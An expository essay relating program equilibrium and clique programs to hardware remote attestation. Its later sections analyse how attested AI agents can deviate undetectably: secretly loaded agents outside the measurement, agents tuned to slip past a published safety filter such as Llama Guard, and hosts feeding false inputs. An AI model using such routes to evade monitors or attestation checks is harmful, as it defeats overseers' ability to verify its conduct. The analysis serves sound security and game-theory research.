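# How closely remote attestation matches the assumptions of program equilibrium

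## Program games and attested execution

Program equilibrium is a concept from game theory for games in which players submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the others before it picks an action, so its behaviour can depend on their code. Remote attestation is a feature of certain processors that lets them sign a statement of which code they are running, and someone across a network can check the signature. Engineers built it so that people could trust computations on machines they do not own, and game theory had no part in its design. Still, it is probably the closest thing in practice to the mutual reading of code that program equilibrium assumes.

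### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Player 1 does better by defecting either way, so player 1 doesn't have to guess what player 2 will do, and the same is true for player 2. Both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

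Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. Promising to cooperate doesn't change this, because the rules don't bind players to their promises.

### Handing in a program

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) builds a program game from an ordinary game, here called the base game. Each principal, meaning a person or organisation that collects a payoff, submits a program written in an agreed language. A computer runs all the programs. Each program can refer to the text of every other, and ends by naming an action in the base game or a probability for each action, from which the computer then draws. The principals receive the base-game payoffs of those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which is a set of submitted programs such that no principal gains by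 submitting a different one.

The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file, which another program can open and compare with another file. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces program games back to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, but later work builds on Tennenholtz's formulation.

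Several details of the model matter a good deal when the programs run on real machines. Tennenholtz's language has no loops, so every program in it halts. He allowed richer languages on the condition that each program reaches an action whatever the other programs are. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) later allowed general programs and instead made payoffs shrink with computation time. By stipulation, a principal who submits a faulty program receives a payoff worse than any in the base game. The chosen actions take effect in parallel, as in any one-shot game. Tennenholtz remarked that the computer running the programs only determines the actions and need not be the authority that carries them out. He treated this as a standard modelling convention, and it is one, but it leaves open who does carry them out.

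A more recent notation makes the dependence explicit. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, write run(π‖π′) for the action that program π outputs when its input is program π′. Two submitted programs π₁ and π₂ then produce the pair

(run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁)),

and payoffs follow from that pair. Nothing else appears in the formula: no clock, no network, no operator who restarts a machine. For the formula to make sense, the permitted programs have to halt against one another, and Duclaux and colleagues call a set with this property mutually halting. They also describe the classical requirement, that each program gets the other's exact text, as a strong assumption, and go on to study programs that receive only partial information.

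### The clique program

The simplest program that makes use of all this cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In Tennenholtz's language, where DO(1,0) means "cooperate" and DO(0,1) means "defect", it reads:

`IF P1 = P2 THEN DO(1,0); ELSE DO(0,1); STOP;`

This program is called CliqueBot in the later literature and the clique program here. If both principals submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each principal gets a payoff of 3.

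Is that an equilibrium? Fix player 2's program and let player 1 try every alternative. There are infinitely many, but they all have one thing in common, which is that their text differs from the clique program's. So player 2's program finds a mismatch and defects. Whatever player 1's new program does, it does against a defector:

- if it defects, player 1 gets 1;
- if it cooperates, player 1 gets 0;
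- if it cooperates with probability p, player 1 gets 1 − p on average.

The best of these is 1, less than the 3 that player 1 had before. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for player 2, and neither principal gains by submitting a different program. Cooperation is therefore stable in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma without reputation or an outside enforcer of promises.

If Player 1 submits a program that looks cooperative but defects, its text will differ from the expected text, and any difference triggers the punishment. Harmless differences, such as an extra space or a renamed variable, trigger it too. Cooper and colleagues give the example of two communities that write slightly different versions of the clique program and end up defecting on each other. Two programs that always defect are also still in equilibrium, since the best available payoff against such a program is 1. Someone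 therefore still has to choose between the equilibria of the base game and those that program games add.

A program in Tennenholtz's language refers to the two submitted files by name, P1 and P2, and the computer supplies their contents. The program therefore doesn't need to contain a copy of its own text.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz went on to show how much else this device can stabilise. His result uses two terms. A payoff for each player is feasible if the players can reach it by choosing actions, possibly at random and independently of each other. It is individually rational if no player gets less than a certain floor, the threat point. For player i the threat point is

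vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff),

that is, the most player i can still get when the others do their best to hold the payoff down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the harshest thing player 2 can do is defect, player 1's best reply is to defect as well, and so v₁ = 1. By symmetry v₂ = 1.

The theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. It is called a "folk theorem" after similar results about repeated games, where the threat of punishment in later rounds sustains such payoffs, as reading code does here.

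For the proof, Tennenholtz built a larger version of the clique program. It contains a table listing each player's planned action and, for each player i, the actions by which the others can keep i's payoff to at most vᵢ. The program compares its own text with every other submitted text. If only player i's text differs, it plays its part in punishing i. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the plan. Every principal submits the same file, and the program finds the right entry using a built-in variable, MY INDEX, which holds the number of the player it runs for. A principal i who deviates alone gets at most vᵢ, which by assumption is no more than the plan gives.

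With the payoffs above, the theorem covers more than mutual cooperation. For example, player 1 could always cooperate while player 2 cooperates with probability ½. Player 1 then expects ½·3 + ½·0 = 1.5, and player 2 expects ½·3 + ½·5 = 4. Both are above 1, so two programs can carry out this plan in equilibrium. Player 2's expected payoff can rise further, until player 2 cooperates only a third of the time and player 1 expects exactly 1. If player 2 cooperated any less, player 1 would do better by submitting a program that always defects, which gets at least 1 against any program. For the same reason, no program equilibrium of this game gives either player less than 1, which rules out the outcome (0, 5).

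The definition of feasible requires players to randomise "independently", which in some games rules out payoffs they could reach with a shared coin. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this requirement rules out none, because separate randomisation already reaches all of those payoffs.

### Enclaves, measurements and quotes

All of this assumes a computer that both principals trust to run their programs and to give each program the other's text. Two companies that each run their own data centre have no such computer, but they may have processors that support attested execution.

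Such a processor can run a program as an enclave, which shields the program's memory and execution from the host (whoever operates the machine), including the operating system. Products differ in how much they protect. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares the main ones. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extends the protection to the memory of a graphics processor. Customers usually use these products when they rent a machine and do not trust its owner. In a program game, the owner is normally the principal, so the party with the strongest motive to interfere with the program also owns the hardware it runs on.

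When the host loads a program into an enclave, the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the code and data, called the enclave's measurement. A hash is a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. On SGX, the measurement is called MRENCLAVE. Gramine's *Introduction to SGX* describes it as a SHA-256 hash of the enclave's initial state. TDX and SEV-SNP hash the initial state of the virtual machine in much the same way.

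A quote is a statement signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. It contains the measurement and a small field that the enclave can fill with arbitrary data. The recipient checks the signature, then compares the measurement with a reference value, the hash of the program it expected. This helps only if the recipient knows what code the hash represents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, notes that when an AI agent's code is secret, a quote can show that a particular piece of code ran, but someone who has never seen the code can't learn from the hash how it behaves.

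*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the internet's standards body, defines terms for the parties involved. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. Most deployments are one-way, with a customer checking a server, but the architecture lets one machine hold several roles at once. In a program game, each enclave would hold all three.

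### A handshake between two enclaves

Mutual attestation is two one-way attestations, one in each direction. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) describes the message flow in detail, and for two enclaves A and B it goes roughly as follows.

1. Launch. Each host loads its principal's program into an enclave, and the processor measures it.
2. Challenge. Each enclave generates a nonce (a random number for one-time use) and a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public. It sends the nonce and the public key to the other enclave.
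3. Key agreement. Each enclave combines its own private key with the other's public key. The mathematics of the exchange gives both the same secret, from which they derive an encryption key. The hosts carry the messages, but cannot compute the secret from them.
4. Quote. B obtains a quote from its processor and puts into the free field a hash of A's nonce, the two public keys and a value derived from the shared secret. A does the same with B's nonce.
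5. Verification. A checks that the signature on B's quote leads back to the manufacturer, that the free field matches the current exchange, and that the measurement equals the reference value. B checks A's quote in the same way.
6. Output. When both checks have succeeded, the enclaves exchange any further messages under the encryption key, and each program outputs its action.

The nonce and keys in the free field prevent two kinds of deception. Without the nonce, a host could record a good quote today and replay it next month, when its machine runs something else. Without the keys, a host could launch the right program, collect a genuine quote from it, and then use a different program for the conversation. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested both kinds of binding on an emulated security chip. The checker rejected an old quote replayed under a new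 nonce and a forged result attached to a valid quote. The emulation demonstrates the protocol but gives no evidence about the strength of any actual chip.

Step 5 leaves unclear where the reference value comes from. Suppose A's principal writes B's measurement into A's code, and B's principal writes A's measurement into B's. Inserting B's hash into A changes A's hash, so B's principal must update B, which changes B's hash in turn, and the process never settles. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because the computer gives them both files by name.

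One established solution, Imamura notes, is to run the same image on every machine. Each enclave then reads its own measurement from its own quote and checks that its peer's measurement is equal. This is very nearly the clique program, with a hash in place of the program text. MY INDEX also has a counterpart in these systems, an externally supplied parameter that is bound to the quote and assigns each machine its role.

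Imamura's own solution allows the two programs to differ. Stephen Kleene proved a theorem in computability theory showing that a program can always have access to its own source code, and the solution uses an extended form that covers a whole family of programs. Each program carries enough data to reconstruct every member of the family, so it can compute its peer's measurement. Imamura tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where a program has to rebuild its peer's complete image before it can hash it. The rebuild took just under 7 seconds for a very simple program, while hashing the reconstructed source alone took less than a tenth of a second. The circularity therefore adds work but doesn't prevent two principals from matching different programs against each other, provided they generate the pair together.

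Formal work also gives some assurance that reasoning of this kind is sound. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) built a logic for proving facts about systems that mix known enclaves with arbitrary hostile code, and used it for a machine-checked proof about two enclaves that attest to each other. In their model, an untrusted program launches the enclaves and relays their messages, much as a host would. The proof assumes an idealised processor and covers only enclaves on a single machine.

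### The model of attested execution

A comparison with run(π₁‖π₂) requires an equally exact model of the hardware. Pass, Shi and Tramèr provided one in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (2017). They noticed that secure processors with very different designs had converged on one service, and described it as an ideal machine. The machine holds a secret signing key, whose matching public key everyone knows, and a list of the platforms that have such a processor. A host on the list can make two calls to the machine.

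- *install* takes a program. The machine stores it with an empty memory under a fresh random identifier and gives the host the identifier.
- *resume* takes an identifier and an input. The machine runs the stored program on that input and its current memory, saves the new memory, signs the result, and gives the host both the output and the signature.

The signature covers a session label, the enclave's identifier, the program and the output, but not the input. (Real processors sign a hash of the program, as Pass and colleagues mention.) If the other side needs to know the input, the program has to include it in the output. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) does this for an AI agent with a safety filter. The filter program hashes its input together with its response and places the hash in the quote. A user can rely on the hash because the program's code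 is public and is covered by the measurement.

In the model, the host decides which program to install and how many copies, when to resume each copy and with what input, and what to do with any output it receives. The host can't alter the computation or read the memory during a call, and it can't get a signature on an output that the program did not produce.

In a program game, the clique program needs only one evaluation of run(π₁‖π₂), with no operator involved. Under attested execution, each host installs the program and resumes it once to get a signed public key, which it sends to the other host. Each host then resumes its enclave with the message it received as input. The program checks that the signature is valid and covers a program identical to its own, and outputs "cooperate" if so and "defect" otherwise. A principal with money at stake therefore makes at least two calls on each side.

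Pass and colleagues give a similar protocol, in which two enclaves exchange keys, encrypt their owners' inputs and jointly compute a function of them. Each owner verifies the other enclave's signature outside its own enclave, which is reasonable when the aim is to protect an honest owner from a dishonest one. A clique program can't leave this check to its owner, because the construction depends on the program's action following from what it reads. The verification therefore has to happen inside the enclave, as in Imamura's handshake.

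Their theorems also show that two parties who both have such a processor can compute any joint function securely, under a demanding definition that requires the protocol to stay secure whatever else is running alongside it. If only one party has the processor, this is impossible without further trusted set-up. If both processors have trusted clocks, the parties can also guarantee a form of fairness in who receives the result.

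The ideal machine describes what processors are meant to achieve. Pass and colleagues explicitly do not claim that any existing product provably achieves it, and they leave it to each manufacturer to state which attacks its processor resists. SGX, for example, was not designed to stop an attacker who measures timing or power consumption. The model also assumes that the signing key stays secret, which rules out forged quotes. Nine years later, Forough and colleagues judged several of the hardware components mature enough for targeted use, but found no established framework that combines them into end-to-end protection for AI agents.

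### The assumptions side by side

Each step of the deviation check for the clique program relied on the rules of the program game. Player 1 had to choose a program before seeing player 2's. Any change to player 1's program appeared in the text that player 2's program read. The two texts alone determined the two actions, both programs finished, and each principal took the action its program named. The table pairs each of these assumptions with the relevant part of attested execution.

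| Assumption | In the program game | What attestation supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous submission | Each principal submits a program without having seen the other's | A measurement taken at launch, and a nonce that ties the quote to the current exchange |
| Full reading of code | Each program receives the other's complete text | A signed hash of the code and data loaded at launch |
| Output fixed by the two programs | run(π₁‖π₂) depends on π₁ and π₂ only | A signature over the program and its output, for inputs that the host passes in |
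| Certain termination | Every permitted program halts against every other | A signed output for each call that finishes, with the host deciding when to make the next call |
| Output equal to action | Payoffs follow directly from the outputs | A signed output, delivered to the host |

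## What a code measurement reveals about the other program

In Tennenholtz's model, each program receives the other's complete text, whereas an SGX enclave receives a 32-byte hash. Whether the hash is enough depends on what the program would use the text for. It may only need to check whether the other program is the same as one it already has (equality). It may need the text itself, for example to search for a proof about it (reading). Or it may need to determine which action the other program will output in this match (prediction).

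Someone who can read a program's code may still be unable to predict what it will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) argues that even the outcomes of single games between programs with open source code remain counterintuitive and poorly understood. One of the paper's open problems concerned two programs of a few lines each. The first defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and the second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Anyone could read both programs, but nobody had shown what they would do against each other until Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026, for a specific proof system, that the first defects and the second cooperates.

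Checking equality, however, is sometimes enough to predict what the other program will do. The clique program only compares its opponent's file with its own. If the two match, the other program is making the same comparison and will reach the same result. Tennenholtz's larger version, used to prove the folk theorem, also only compares the other texts with its own. Equality checks are therefore enough for every payoff in the folk theorem, and reading the other program's code matters mainly for programs that should cooperate with opponents written differently from themselves.

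### How the processor builds the hash

*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes how SGX computes a measurement. The processor starts the hash when the host creates the enclave. For each 4 KB page of memory that the host adds, the processor feeds the page's position and access permissions into the hash, then its contents in 256-byte pieces. The enclave can run only after a final instruction closes the hash.

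An enclave's measurement depends on the order of loading, so two enclaves with the same code can have different measurements. Equality of measurements is therefore stricter than equality of text. Two clique programs could defect on each other because their hosts used different loading tools, which would be annoying but not exploitable. The dangerous error would be two different programs having the same measurement, which would require a collision in the hash function.

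An SGX quote also contains a hash of the developer's public key. Chen and Zhang point out that an enclave can use this hash to accept any program a given developer has signed. This is convenient for a company whose servers trust each other, but it is useless in a program game if the developer is the opposing principal. That principal can sign a cooperative program and a defecting one with the same key.

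### From a hash to source code

A hash can't be turned back into the program it came from. Anyone who wants to read the other program needs its source code from somewhere else, and then has to check that this source really produces the measured enclave. Imamura writes the check as a composition of two functions. If e is the source code, β is the build procedure that turns it into a runnable file, and μ is the measurement procedure, then the quoted value m should satisfy

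m = μ(β(e)).

This only works if β gives the same output, bit for bit, on the reader's machine as on the developer's. Ordinary build tools often give different outputs because they write the current date or the name of the build folder into the file, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them. A build without such variation is called reproducible.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often developers achieve this. They took candidates from a public list of open-source SGX projects and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. They excluded projects that did not run in an enclave or were no longer active, and marketplace products that required contacting the vendor before purchase, which left 115 deployments. In 88 of these (77%), the developers had not published both the source code and a reference to compare it with, so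 an outsider could not attempt the check.

The team tried to build the remaining 27 from the public instructions and wrote to the developers when a build failed or gave the wrong measurement. Of the 25 that compiled, seven produced the right measurement from public documentation alone, and three more did so after the developers supplied missing details. The total was 10 of 115, or about 9%.

Reproducibility varied with the build tool. The table covers the 84 projects that did not come from academic research.

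| Main build method | Projects | Share reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| Bazel, Nix or Yocto, which fix the exact version of every input | 7 | 43% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 22% |
| Dockerfile (a recipe for building an image) | 11 | 18% |
| Not specified | 57 | 5% |

The groups are small (43% is three projects out of seven), but the association between build tool and reproducibility was statistically significant (p = 0.012). By processor, 29% of the SEV-SNP projects, 9% of the SGX projects, and none of the three TDX projects were reproducible, but these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.099).

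Many of the build mismatches that Wilde and colleagues could trace had mundane causes. To reproduce one Microsoft framework, a builder needed the name of the folder on Microsoft's build server. Gramine's documentation named one version of Linux, but its release was built on another. Two products generated a new security certificate during every build and placed it inside the measured code, so no two builds could match. A blockchain project included a signature made with its secret key. The cause remains unknown for 11 of the 17 projects that stayed unreproducible.

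The team also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, and only one described reproducibility as a priority. Another reported that adding it to an existing project took one full-time employee five to six weeks.

So reading the other program through attestation is possible but uncommon. The 9% probably reflects habits more than technical limits, since the sample includes many research prototypes and few developers faced a customer who insisted on rebuilding the code. Two principals with money at stake would have a better reason to make their code rebuildable. They could also use what Imamura calls an attestable build, which runs in an enclave that signs a statement linking the source code to the resulting measurement. The reader then doesn't have to rebuild the code but must trust the maker of the processor that ran the build.

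A clique program only tests whether the two programs are equal, but the principal who submits it still needs to know what its code does. Suppose player 1 sends player 2 a compiled file, describes it as the clique program, and player 2 submits a copy without checking the source. The program could contain an extra line that makes it defect whenever it runs for player 1. Both enclaves would then have the same measurement and both checks would succeed, but player 1 would get 5 and player 2 would get 0. A principal therefore has to read the source of the program it submits, or rely on someone who has. Whoever reads the source needs a reproducible build to confirm that the file was built from it.

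### The clique program with hashes

Once the principals have a trustworthy file, each can run the hash version of the clique program. The program reads its own measurement, m, from a quote about itself, and cooperates only if the other enclave's quote is valid and also contains m.

If the clique program accepted m as an ordinary input from its host, player 2 could exploit player 1 by running the genuine program with a wrong value of m. Player 2's program would find that player 1's correct measurement did not match m, and would defect. Its quote would still show the clique program's measurement and would not reveal the wrong input, so player 1's program would cooperate. Player 2 would get 5 instead of 3.

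The same thing happens if the host checks the other side's quote, as in the two-party protocol of Pass and colleagues, and passes the verdict to the enclave. A host can then gain by reporting a failed check that in fact succeeded. (Even when the program does the checking itself, the host still decides which messages reach its enclave, and this gives it other ways to cause a mismatch.)

For outcomes in which the players do different things, the common program also needs to know which player it is running for. The host supplies this as a role parameter, and the program puts it into the quote. Consider again the plan in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time, which gives player 1 an expected 1.5 and player 2 an expected 4. If the program compared only measurements, player 1 could launch it in the role of player 2. Both programs would then cooperate half the time,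 and player 1 would expect

¼·3 + ¼·0 + ¼·5 + ¼·1 = 2.25.

That is better than 1.5, so the plan would not be an equilibrium. The program has to defect unless the measurements are equal and the other program's quote shows the other role. Imamura adds that the role in a quote can be trusted only if someone has confirmed from the source code that the program can't change its role after launch and acts on the role it reports.

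### Two programs that name each other

A common file is awkward when the principals want to run different programs. Writing each measurement into the other program leads to the endless updating described earlier. To see whether any pair of values could work, write A[b] for player 1's program with the value b inserted, B[a] for player 2's program with a inserted, and H for the hash. The two measurements would have to satisfy

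a = H(A[b]) and b = H(B[a]),

and therefore a = H(A[H(B[a])]). Such a value may exist. But for a good hash function nobody knows a better way to find it than trial and error, and with 256 bits that means something like 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

One way round this is to pass in the expected measurement as data instead of including it in the measured code. SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP each have a field that the host can fill at launch. The field does not affect the measurement, the host can't change it later, and it appears in the quote. Player 1's program, A, can then contain B's measurement in its code, while player 2 launches B with A's measurement in the field. A has to check both B's code and the field. If it checked only the code, player 2 could put a wrong value in the field. B would then fail to recognise A and defect, while A would recognise B and cooperate, and player 2 would get a payoff of 5.

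Imamura describes Decent, a system that extends the idea to groups. After launch, each enclave loads a list of the measurements its group accepts, and the list becomes part of the credential it shows to others. An enclave accepts a peer if the peer's measurement is on the list and the peer holds an identical list. This is in effect a clique test that requires matching lists but allows different programs.

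Chen and Zhang found a way to keep everything needed to derive the other program's measurement inside the measured code. SHA-256 processes its input in order, so someone who knows the intermediate state of the hash after part of the input can finish the calculation without having seen that part. Each principal computes the intermediate hash of its own program, excluding a shared table T, and both principals put the two values into T. Each enclave loads T last. If C₂ is the rest of player 2's program, its measurement is H(C₂ followed by T). Player 1's enclave has the intermediate hash of C₂ and its own copy of T, so it can complete the calculation. Supporting up to 85 enclaves took 62 KB of memory in each, and deriving one measurement took about 22 microseconds. The machine-checked proof by Rousseau and colleagues about two mutually attesting enclaves covers this protocol.

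With the table of intermediate hashes, an enclave can check that it is talking to the agreed program, but it can't read the source to find out what that program does. A company can therefore take part without showing anyone its source code. With the construction from Kleene's theorem that Imamura uses, each program can do both, because it can reconstruct the other's full source at runtime. To prove something about its opponent, a program needs this second construction or must get the source from elsewhere.

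In all these arrangements, the principals have to agree on the permitted programs, or at least exchange hashes, before launch. This adds little work for a clique program, since the principals had to agree on a file anyway.

### Programs with partial information

Between a program that sees everything and a program that sees nothing there are many intermediate cases, and Duclaux and colleagues built a model to cover them. Let Σ be the finite set of permitted programs. A transparency map τ₁ assigns to each program that player 2 might submit a belief, meaning a probability distribution over Σ. Player 1's program receives this belief as its input instead of player 2's code. A second map, τ₂, does the same for player 2's program. The programs π₁ and π₂ now produce the actions

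(run(π₁‖τ₁(π₂)), run(π₂‖τ₂(π₁))).

If each map assigns every program a certain and correct belief about which program it is, this is the ordinary program game. If each map assigns the same belief to every program, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game.

The central definition concerns changes that the other side can't see. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive, and every action x, there is a permitted program ρ such that

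- τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so player 2's program receives the same belief as before;
- run(ρ‖μ) = x, so the new program plays x.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which no player randomises between programs) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

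Suppose the programs in a pure program equilibrium play a₁ and a₂, but player 1 would do better with some other action x against a₂. By the definition, player 1 can submit a program ρ that plays x and looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays a₂. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, which contradicts equilibrium. So a₁ must be a best reply to a₂, and by the same argument a₂ is a best reply to a₁. Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game is also a program equilibrium, because each player can submit a program that plays its equilibrium action regardless of input.

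The first half of the argument applies to each player separately. If only player 1 has undetectable deviations, player 1's action must still be a best reply, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting. Player 2 then won't cooperate and get 0, because submitting a program that always defects guarantees at least 1. So one player with undetectable deviations is enough to rule out cooperation in a pure equilibrium of this game.

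The definition provides a hidden alternative to every program in Σ, but the proof needs only one to break a particular equilibrium. That alternative must look like the program the player was supposed to submit and earn more against the opponent's action. This makes the argument easy to apply to real systems, where the question is whether a principal could make its attested program defect without changing the information the other enclave receives.

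Testing a program from outside usually can't rule out that it will behave differently in the real interaction. In an example from Duclaux and colleagues, a player observes only how the other program behaves on a set of test inputs, so the other player can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Testing can deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction.

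A measurement does much better, even when the recipient recognises only one hash. Suppose each program can tell whether the other is the clique program but, if it isn't, learns nothing more about it. That is enough to support the equilibrium. Only the clique program produces its hash, so a player who replaces it with anything else loses the other side's cooperation.

### Cooperation as transparency increases

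Duclaux and colleagues also ran computer experiments on the cases in between. They used eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and several that search for proofs or simulate. The payoffs were 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone.

The programs' information about their opponents was blurred in two ways. In one version, programs looked similar if they behaved similarly against the other members of the set, and in the other, if their code was similar. At transparency level 0, a program's input contained no information about its opponent's identity, and at level 1, the input identified the opponent exactly. Each program also had a caution level. A program with caution 0.8, for example, cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate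 if it knew that opponent's identity.

For each combination, the team listed the equilibria. It also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With caution 0.8 and blurring by behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. With caution 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for blurring by behaviour and 0.07 for blurring by code. With caution 1, cooperation required full transparency.

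A few populations at low transparency cycled without settling. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs, so the team had to assume an answer. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

The threshold of 0.07 does not show that attested programs can cooperate on little information, because players in the experiments could choose only among eight fixed programs. A principal who writes its own code can take any cooperative program and change only its final action. If the quote does not cover that change, the other enclave receives the same input as before, however informative the quote is about everything else.

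### Code loaded after the measurement

Many attested systems leave part of what they run out of the quote, often on purpose. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, for example, a developer runs an AI agent as an online service and wants to show users that a published safety filter checks the agent's responses, without revealing the agent's instructions. The filter sits inside a public wrapper program, which the enclave measures at launch. The wrapper then loads the agent as a secret input. A user who checks the quote learns that this wrapper processed this request and produced this response, but not which agent the wrapper loaded.

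In simulated attacks, the check detected every change to the filter's code (10 of 10), the quote (100 of 100) and the response (100 of 100). The attacks did not include replacing the private agent. Doing so would not have changed the quote, because the design is meant to keep the agent private.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with this arrangement, both principals run the same public wrapper, and each loads a private agent that picks the action. The measurement is the same whichever agent is loaded, so each principal can replace a cooperating agent with a defecting one without changing what the other side sees. Both players therefore have undetectable deviations, and the theorem leaves only mutual defection, even if the two enclaves exchange valid quotes.

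The unmeasured part matters only if it can affect the action. If the wrapper chose between cooperating and defecting, and the private agent only wrote an accompanying message, a clique program in the wrapper would still work however much the agents differed.

The filter could in principle provide something in between, particularly in games where an action is a long text, such as a draft contract, and a classifier has to label it as cooperation or defection. Suppose the filter recognises a defection with probability q and replaces it with cooperation. A principal whose agent defects against a cooperator then expects a payoff of 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q, which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation unless the filter is perfect. A harsher wrapper could warn the other enclave before either acts, so that both defect. The defecting agent's principal then expects q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, which is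 below 3 when q is greater than one half.

One of the filters in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of unsafe content. If it caught defections at the same rate, the harsher wrapper would narrowly deter them, with an expected payoff of 2.84 for the deviator. But this rate comes from ordinary test data, and *Proof-of-Guardrail* warns that a principal who can study the published filter will look for an agent that gets past it. False alarms would also trigger punishment between two agents that meant to cooperate.

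The same work suggests that the wrapper should accept only prompts, not executable code, as late-loaded material. This prevents the agent from running commands inside the enclave to switch off the filter. The agent could still deviate undetected, because a prompt can instruct it to defect. The tested system has a further gap because its language model ran on an outside service. The wrapper's code shows which service it contacts, but the measurement does not cover the model that answers.

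The direct remedy is to measure everything that can influence the action. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes this for a funding agency that uses a language model to score applications. The measurement covers the software, the model's weights, the scoring rules and the prompt template. A verifier compares it with a manifest that the agency signed and published in advance. Some hardware can also record material loaded after launch. TDX has four extra registers that software can update while the virtual machine runs, and a program can write a hash of each late-loaded file into them.

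These registers help only if the other enclave checks them. When Wilde and colleagues rebuilt one TDX system, the launch measurement and one of the extra registers matched the published values, but the other three registers did not. A verifier that accepted this partial match would let its opponent change whatever those three registers record.

Recording the hash of a private agent has limited value if the other side has never seen the agent's code. The hash shows whether the agent is the same one as last time, which could matter between players who meet repeatedly. In a one-shot game, the other program has no known hash to compare it with and can't read the agent's code from it.

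Even a complete measurement of a program isn't enough to predict what it will do. Bicakci stresses that attestation can show that the approved model and rules processed an application, but not that the model judged it well. Similarly, two principals who measure the same language model and prompt can each verify that the other runs the agreed weights, and can read all of those weights, but they can't work out from them whether the model will cooperate.

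## Programs that prove facts about each other's code

The clique program defects on any program whose text differs from its own, even if the difference is harmless. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a version in C++ and a version in Python would always defect on each other. When programs are compared by their measurements, two principals can get different hashes even from the same source if they use different compiler versions. If one of them installs a security update, cooperation stops until the other installs it too.

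A list of acceptable programs helps a little, although its author has to make sure that every program on it would cooperate back. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that people then have to do all the reasoning in advance. A program that relies on such a list defects against any new program, however cooperative, until someone adds it to the list. Barasz and colleagues looked for a program that can work out for itself whether its opponent will cooperate.

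### Cooperating on proof

A proof-based program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call their version FairBot and put no limit on the length of the proof. A real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's version considers only proofs of at most k characters.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express statements about what a program does because a program is a file, and a file is in effect one very long number. A computer can check mechanically whether a given string is a valid proof.

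Suppose player 1 submits a proof-based program. If player 2's program always cooperates, there is a short proof of this, and player 1's program finds it if k is large enough. If player 2's program defects, there is no proof that it cooperates, as long as the formal system is sound (proves only true statements). So player 1's program never cooperates when player 2's program defects, and player 1 never gets 0.

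When both principals submit this program, both copies cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem certain to end without a proof. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both programs would defect.

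### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □p for "p has a proof". The theorem is:

if the system proves □p → p, then it proves p.

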